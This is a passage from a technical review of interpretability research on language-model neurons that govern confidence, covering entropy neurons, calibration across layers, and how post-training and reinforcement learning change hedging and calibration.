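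### Which neurons persist through training

Models learn overall token frequencies very early, but the plateau for rare tokens develops late. At early checkpoints in *Emergent Specialization*, the power law also fits the top-ranked neurons. Later, the top four or five rise above the power-law line, and by the end of training about 20 do. The gap in Hill exponents also appears after the first phase of training and, according to the conference abstract, keeps growing.

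One likely reason for the delay is that models see few examples of rare tokens. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, over 200 billion training tokens, the rarest group of tokens provides about a millionth as much gradient signal as the most common group. The estimate is for the vectors that represent input tokens, but examples in which a rare token is the right prediction are just as scarce.

The first paper compares the sharp bend between the power-law and rapid-decay parts to a phase transition in physics. A bend in a ranking of a few thousand neurons is weak evidence for this. The evidence would be stronger if the bend also became sharper in larger models.

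These curves follow ranks, so they don't show whether the same neurons stay at the top. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, did follow individual neurons. They used the method of Gurnee and colleagues to find universal neurons, those with close counterparts in other training runs, in five GPT-2 Small models at three checkpoints. The table shows the share of neurons that counted as universal for different cut-offs in excess correlation:

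| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

By the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons at the 0.5 cut-off had already reached 83% of its value at the last checkpoint. Most universal neurons must therefore form before the first checkpoint. Over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, rising to over 90% in the last two layers, where prediction and suppression neurons are common. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Nandan and colleagues didn't classify the neurons by their effect on the output, but these results make it likely that many output-side neurons take on their roles fairly early.

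Zeroing the universal neurons raised the loss and changed the predictions far more than zeroing non-universal ones. According to the paper, removing all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect. That would be very surprising, since they make up about 94% of the model's neurons, and the comparison group may have been smaller. When the researchers ablated universal neurons one layer at a time, those in the first layer had by far the largest effect, even though the last layers are among the most stable.

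Other evidence suggests continual change. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. Even near the end of training, about 30% of each set changed every 20,000 to 30,000 steps, more than measurement noise would explain. Many of the neurons that dropped out returned later. For the 16 elements where grammar determines the next token, the loss at those positions levelled off within the first 4% of training, but after that the model still depended increasingly on whichever neurons were currently in the set.

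Wilam argues that the two results are compatible because they concern different neurons. Universal neurons are the few with close matches in other runs, whereas each of Wilam's sets contains 7,373 neurons, many of them near the cut-off. The plateau is much smaller, but it is also the top of a ranking, so neurons could enter and leave it without changing its overall shape. Listing the plateau neurons at each Pythia checkpoint would show whether training strengthens the same neurons or keeps replacing them.

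## 2025 and 2026: how far these neurons explain calibration and hedging

"Confidence" can refer to at least three properties of a language model, and a neuron that controls one does not necessarily control the others. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra".

- The spread of next-token probabilities describes a single prediction. It is narrow if "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.95 and wide if several cities share the probability.
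- Answer calibration describes many answers together. The model is well calibrated if about 95% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.95 are right.
- Stated confidence is part of the text. The model might write "I am 30% sure" and give the token "30" a probability of 0.99 as it does so. That prediction has very low entropy, although the stated confidence is low.

The neuron experiments described so far mostly measured the first property, through entropy and the divergence from the unigram distribution. They also measured loss, which depends as much on how well a model ranks tokens as on its calibration. Baroni and colleagues measured calibration, but for whole GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm. None of these experiments measured what a model writes about its own certainty.

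### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of answer calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by the probability that the model gave them. For each bin B_m, they compare the average probability, conf(B_m), with the share of right answers, acc(B_m):

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a probability of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right, and answers another 40 with a probability of 0.5 and gets 22 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. Because both measures use absolute values, they don't show that this model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

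ECE also depends only on the chosen answer, not on where the remaining probability goes. Two neurons that lower the chosen answer's probability by the same amount have the same effect on ECE, even if one moves that probability to plausible alternatives and the other to rare words that don't fit.

### Dedicated calibrators in the last layer

There is good reason to expect calibration to happen at the very end of the network, because the last MLP has access to everything the earlier layers computed and no later layer can undo its changes. The entropy neurons fit this expectation, since they change the scale of all logits at once. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 11.2378 prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong but slightly increases the loss elsewhere.

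The best evidence that such neurons matter comes from GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the top three entropy neurons raises the loss only if LayerNorm's denominator can change. In the same experiments, Baroni and colleagues found that after those three neurons were ablated, the models with and without LayerNorm had matching entropies, but their losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%. Something other than these neurons must therefore contribute to the overconfidence of the models without LayerNorm. Matching entropies also don't guarantee equally good predictions, because two models can be equally confident on average while one of them is confident in the wrong places.

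### Calibration spread over several layers

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for calibration in earlier layers too. They gave open models multiple-choice questions, mainly from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. They used the logit lens to read off a provisional answer to each question after every layer, then calculated the accuracy, ECE and MCE for each layer.

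Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, showed the clearest pattern on the humanities questions:

| Layers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 22 | Close to the 25% expected from guessing | No clear change yet |
| 22 to 26 | Rises, then levels off | Starts to rise at about layer 25 |
| 25 to 28 | Changes little after layer 26 | Rises |
| 28 to 31 | Changes little | Falls |

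Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a confidence correction phase. They found similar trends in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On reasoning questions, accuracy kept rising gradually, so it was hard to separate better calibration from better answers.

The fall in calibration error after layer 28 doesn't prove that later layers correct an error the model had made. The model never outputs the prediction from layer 28, and training doesn't require that prediction to be calibrated. Some of the apparent overconfidence could also come from the logit lens, which can distort predictions from earlier layers. Repeating the measurement with the tuned lens would help show how much. The choice of readout can affect the result. Joshi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that used trained probes and found the opposite pattern, with the best calibration in the middle layers.

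Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix explain the model's calibration. They removed the smallest 5, 10 or 15% of the matrix's singular values and recomputed the answers. Accuracy hardly changed and expected calibration error changed only slightly, although maximum calibration error changed more. They concluded that these directions play a supporting role.

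This test leaves the main mechanism of the entropy neurons intact. Joshi and colleagues removed the directions from the unembedding, which comes after the final normalisation, so an entropy neuron that lengthens the hidden state still shrinks the logits by the same factor. Their result shows that the weak directions have little direct effect on these answers, but the neurons that write into those directions could still matter.

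### A direction that improves calibration

Since calibration improved over the last three layers, Joshi and colleagues averaged what those layers add to the residual stream. With A_i for the residual stream after layer i, they computed

c_i = (A_i − A_(i−1)) / ‖A_i − A_(i−1)‖, ĉ = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3

They then added a positive multiple of this calibration direction, ηĉ, to the residual stream while the model answered questions. In Phi-2 this lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The calibration direction wasn't confined to the weak directions of the unembedding, so it is not just the average output of the entropy neurons.

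However, adding almost any vector would shrink the logits through the final normalisation, as the output of an entropy neuron does. A vector half as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it would cut the other components' contributions by 11%. This would make an overconfident model better calibrated even if the vector had nothing to do with calibration. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement is specific to ĉ.

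The direction didn't carry over to Mistral or Llama 2, and the experiments cover only questions that the model answers with a single token. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence for a calibration subspace as weak.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Researchers studying entropy neurons measure how removing a neuron changes the output, while Joshi and colleagues measure the depth at which the readout becomes calibrated, so their findings can both be correct. In Phi-2, the calibration error falls over three layers, the last of which contains the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Those neurons could cause some of the drop in the last layer, but not the improvement before it. Such neurons can also occur before the last layer. In GPT-2 Medium, neuron 22.2882, one of the two with opposite effects on entropy, is in the second-to-last layer.

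If the logit lens is reliable, the evidence shows that last-layer neurons don't do all the calibrating in Phi-2. To estimate how much they do, one could mean-ablate the model's entropy neurons and compare the resulting increase in the ECE of the final answers with the drop in ECE between layers 28 and 31.

Multiple-choice tests would be less suitable for the other kinds of neuron. A suppression neuron that lowers the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D" equally doesn't change their relative probabilities. A frequency shift would raise or lower the probability of "A" because "A" is also a common English word, which has little to do with uncertainty about the answer. A null result on MMLU would therefore be weak evidence about whether these neurons contribute to hedging in ordinary text.

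### The same entropy neurons before and after post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* examined whether changes to entropy neurons explain this. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and intermediate versions trained only on example answers. Largely the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after post-training, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't account for the change in confidence.

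The overlap makes it unlikely that post-training creates many new entropy neurons or destroys old ones. But post-training could still change when and how strongly these neurons activate. If it halved an entropy neuron's activation whenever the model answers a user, the list of entropy neurons would stay the same, but the answers would be more confident. Ruling this out would require recording the neurons' activations on the same conversations before and after post-training, and ablating the neurons in both versions of the model.

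### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested entropy neurons on prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then repeats "Paris is the capital of" for the model to complete. "Italy" counts as an answer from the context, "France" counts as an answer from stored knowledge, and anything else counts as neither. The false statements used answers to which the model assigned especially low probability.

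Earlier researchers had found entropy neurons partly by their large output weights. Tighidet and colleagues dropped this criterion and selected neurons whose output weights lie mostly in the weak directions of the unembedding and have similar effects on all logits. This gave 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that met both criteria had smaller weights than most others, so a search for large weights would have missed them. Neurons with small weights can still have a sizable effect in gated models such as Llama 3, because their activations can be large.

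They then mean-ablated the selected neurons together and counted how often the source of the answer changed. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of the same size. The table gives the control averages in brackets.

| Model | Answers that changed source | Percentile among random sets | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
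| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context, and the fourth column supports this in four of the five models. They also describe the neurons as favouring stored knowledge over the context, but the last column offers little support for that. In three models, ablating entropy neurons changed stored-knowledge answers into copied ones less often than ablating random neurons did, and only Mistral shows a clear effect in the expected direction. Most of the shifts happened where the model had given neither a stored-knowledge answer nor a copied one.

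The small numbers are expected, because the experiment can hardly detect a change in confidence. The models always output their most likely token, and rescaling all the logits never changes which token that is. Any change of answer must therefore come from something other than rescaling, such as a neuron's small direct effect on the logits or, in models that have one, the final bias. An entropy neuron could halve the probability of "Italy" without changing any answer in this test. Comparing the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" with and without the neurons would be more informative.

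The result also depends on the value that replaces the activations. In GPT-2, replacing them with their average changed the source of 0.3% of answers, but replacing them with their most common value changed it for 93.8%. In Llama 3 8B, raising the activations to three standard deviations above average changed it for 99.5%. Such interventions probably disrupt the output far more than the neurons' normal variation does.

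### What nobody has repeated for the other neurons

These three studies examine entropy neurons or whole layers, and none repeats its tests on token frequency or suppression neurons. Tighidet and colleagues list their restriction to entropy neurons as a limitation.

The conflict test would be a better fit for token frequency neurons, since a frequency shift can change the most likely token. One of the Phi-1.5 prompts states that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. The model first answered "English", then switched to "Japanese" when its entropy neurons were ablated. "English" is probably the more common word in the training text, so a neuron that promotes common tokens would promote the stored answer here. If the false answer were the more common word, the same neuron would promote the answer given in the context. Sorting the prompts by which answer is more common would separate a general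 preference for stored knowledge from a preference for common words.

Conversations have different token frequencies from web pages, so it is unclear which frequencies these neurons follow after post-training. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on scientific abstracts, its final bias moved towards the new frequencies but stayed closer to the old ones. Token frequency neurons might do the same, in which case an assistant would still shift its predictions partly by the frequencies of its pretraining text. Researchers could check this by measuring each neuron's frequency-mediated share with the pretraining frequencies and again with the conversation frequencies.

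For suppression neurons, the most useful comparison would be before and after post-training, to see whether the same neurons still fire when their tokens are likely and whether the suppressed tokens are correct more often. For example, if post-training changes how often a year follows "in", a neuron that correctly lowered year logits before could start to lower them too much.

### Entropy and surprise inside the network

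Models also represent uncertainty well before the last layer, but not all of these representations affect the output. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, examined the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped hidden states by the entropy of the upcoming prediction and averaged each group, which gave an ordered curve from low to high entropy. They did the same for input surprise, −log P(token), where P is the probability the model had given the token it just read.

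Entropy and surprise could both be read from the hidden states, but only changing surprise had much effect on output entropy. Pushing the hidden states towards groups whose entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats moved output entropy by just 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 nats on web text. The slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, whereas a representation that sets output entropy should give a slope near 1. Pushing the hidden states towards higher surprise raised output entropy by roughly as much as the surprise itself. The comparison isn't quite even, because the surprise experiment changed the first 40 layers and the entropy experiment changed only 17, though the entropy push was larger in each layer.

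Natural tokens showed the same relationship. If H is the entropy before a token and S its surprise, the next prediction's entropy changes by approximately

ΔH / H = a (S − H) / H + b

A token that is more surprising than expected therefore makes the next prediction less certain. The slope a was similar for base and instruction-tuned models. The constant b was near zero on web text but strongly negative in conversations, where entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected.

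An entropy neuron could plausibly take the surprise signal as input and turn it into a change of scale, although G. and Lindsey didn't trace the signal to any neuron and say that the mechanism is unclear. On repeated text, the tokens are unsurprising, which should lower entropy, but neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small raises it. The neuron could be limiting a drop in entropy that other components produce.

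### Early signals of whether an answer will be right

The probability of the next token can be a poor guide to whether an answer will be right, especially if the model reasons at length first. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) predicted correctness from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They trained a small network on the hidden states of early layers and then removed most of its inputs. Fewer than 1% of the hidden state's entries were enough to predict correctness, and they call these entries value neurons. Value neurons are entries of the residual stream, which every layer can add to, and not MLP neurons with their own input and output weights.

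Across four models and two tests, the value neurons in layers 2 to 4 predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.67. AUC is the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is chance. The next-token probability reached 0.48, the models' stated confidence 0.52, and question length alone 0.62. The early layers therefore contain some information about the outcome, but much of it may be about how hard a question looks. The value neurons also had an advantage because their score uses the best-performing number of entries for each model.

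In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of these entries in layer 5 to zero reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 1.2%, while zeroing random entries reduced it only to 74.4%. In layer 2, zeroing these entries hurt reasoning but hardly affected factual recall. These results don't yet show that the entries matter because they represent the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and point out that the entries may overlap with those that have unusually large values. Removing such outliers can disrupt a model for other reasons, as it did in Pythia-12B.

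If information about the likely outcome is available by layer 2, last-layer neurons could respond to an estimate from earlier layers instead of making their own. Their contribution to calibration would then depend on how good that estimate is.

### Putting confidence into words

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence p after answering a factual question. It received a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

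q (2p − p²) − (1 − q) p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest at p = q, so the best policy is to state the true probability of being right.

Training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Rescaling the stated scores instead worked less well. In a separate evaluation, it reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.185 but left 69% of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5, compared with 3% after training.

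Training mostly changed the last step, from internal signal to written number. Using the logit lens, Guo and colleagues found that the original model ended up favouring high numbers whether its answer was right or wrong. The trained model shifted towards low numbers in the late layers when its answer was likely to be wrong. Training barely changed the overall geometry of the hidden states at the number's position in any layer, or the predictions at other positions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had a confidence signal and that training improved how that signal reaches the output.

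Late prediction and suppression neurons could be part of that route, because stating a confidence means choosing among number tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that act on single digits. An entropy neuron is a less likely candidate, since it could raise or lower the probability of "30" but wouldn't make "90" the top choice instead. Guo and colleagues didn't look at individual neurons, so this remains a guess. The late layers changed more in their second experiment, where they trained a model to insert a special marker in its reasoning wherever it was uncertain. The hidden states at the marker drifted further from the original ones with each late layer.

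### Reinforcement learning removes the reason to hedge

Pretraining rewards hedging, but reinforcement learning usually doesn't. Suppose three answers are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model minimises its expected cross-entropy by giving the answers exactly these probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling from the same probabilities gives an average reward of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while always choosing the first answer gives 0.60. This reward therefore favours putting all the probability on the most likely answer.

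Entropy fell in two 2026 studies of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score better than the others. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), the entropy of Pythia 2.8B's first answer token fell steadily during training. In *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost much of its entropy within the first 20 steps of standard GRPO. A version with larger penalties for confident errors kept substantially more, so the size of the drop depends on the training method.

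Tomihari explains the fall without invoking hedging neurons. Hidden states in different contexts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B. So when training reinforces a sampled token by changing the unembedding matrix, it also raises that token's logit in other contexts. The model was already likely to sample the token, so its existing preferences become stronger.

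The unembedding also changed earlier in training than any other part of the model, relative to each part's total change. This matters for every type of neuron discussed here because researchers define them by their effect through the unembedding. If that matrix changes, a neuron can affect the logits differently even if its output weights stay the same, so researchers should repeat direct logit attribution after reinforcement learning. But the change may be small. The overall size of the matrix stayed almost the same in Tomihari's experiments, and the overlap found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* suggests that entropy neurons often survive post-training.

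The fall in entropy also depends strongly on context. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own answers in conversations and 1.74 nats on web text. Its entropy was also lower on its own answers than on those of other models, a difference the base model did not show. In OLMo 3 32B, this difference first appeared after training on example answers, but only in the assistant's turns of a conversation. Preference training then extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning later widened it slightly.

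A fixed change of scale can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered entropy on all text. Something in the network must respond to the context. Entropy neurons formed in pretraining could provide that response by firing differently on the model's own answers, which a comparison of neuron lists wouldn't detect. Reinforcement learning could also leave these neurons unchanged and override them through other components. Recording their activations on the model's own answers and on other text would help distinguish these possibilities.

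### Calibration over a whole generated text

Pretraining adjusts neurons on human text, but in use a model mostly reads its own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether confidence stays at the right level as a model writes. They call a model entropy calibrated if

average entropy on its own generated text = average loss on human text

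Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of generated text with the loss on human text in base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, using encyclopedia articles, stories and program code. Entropy started near the loss but rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss stayed flat or fell slightly. G. and Lindsey found roughly constant entropy when the base Llama 3.1 70B continued web text, but they used only 20 continuations, while Cao and colleagues used 5,000 samples per setting.

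Larger models were hardly better on articles and stories. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was around −0.3, so the same increase in size about halves the error. Cao and colleagues suggest that models go wrong when they sample something rare in their training data. Human text has so many rare items that more data always adds new ones, whereas code has fewer.

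Hedging could make this problem worse. A neuron that moves 1% of the probability to tokens that don't fit usually raises the loss on human text only slightly, and sometimes prevents a large loss. But a model that samples 100 tokens from such predictions has a 63% chance of choosing at least one unsuitable token, which it then continues from. A neuron like 23.417 in Pythia 410M, which pushes common tokens down and rare ones up, could be especially harmful here, even if it lowers the loss on human text. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens would remove much of this harm, but also much of the hedging.

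Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduced entropy, but they also raised the loss on human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that one could in principle avoid this trade-off by adjusting each token's probability as follows:

P′(v) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log P(v) − α F(v)]

F(v) is the expected entropy of the rest of the text if v comes next, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The first term rescales the logits, as an entropy neuron does. The second requires a separate value for each token, which rescaling can't provide. If rare tokens generally lead to less predictable text, a frequency shift towards common tokens could approximate the second term. Neuron 23.417 does the opposite, but pretraining would not have favoured a neuron for this purpose, since it never exposed the model to the consequences of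 its own choices.
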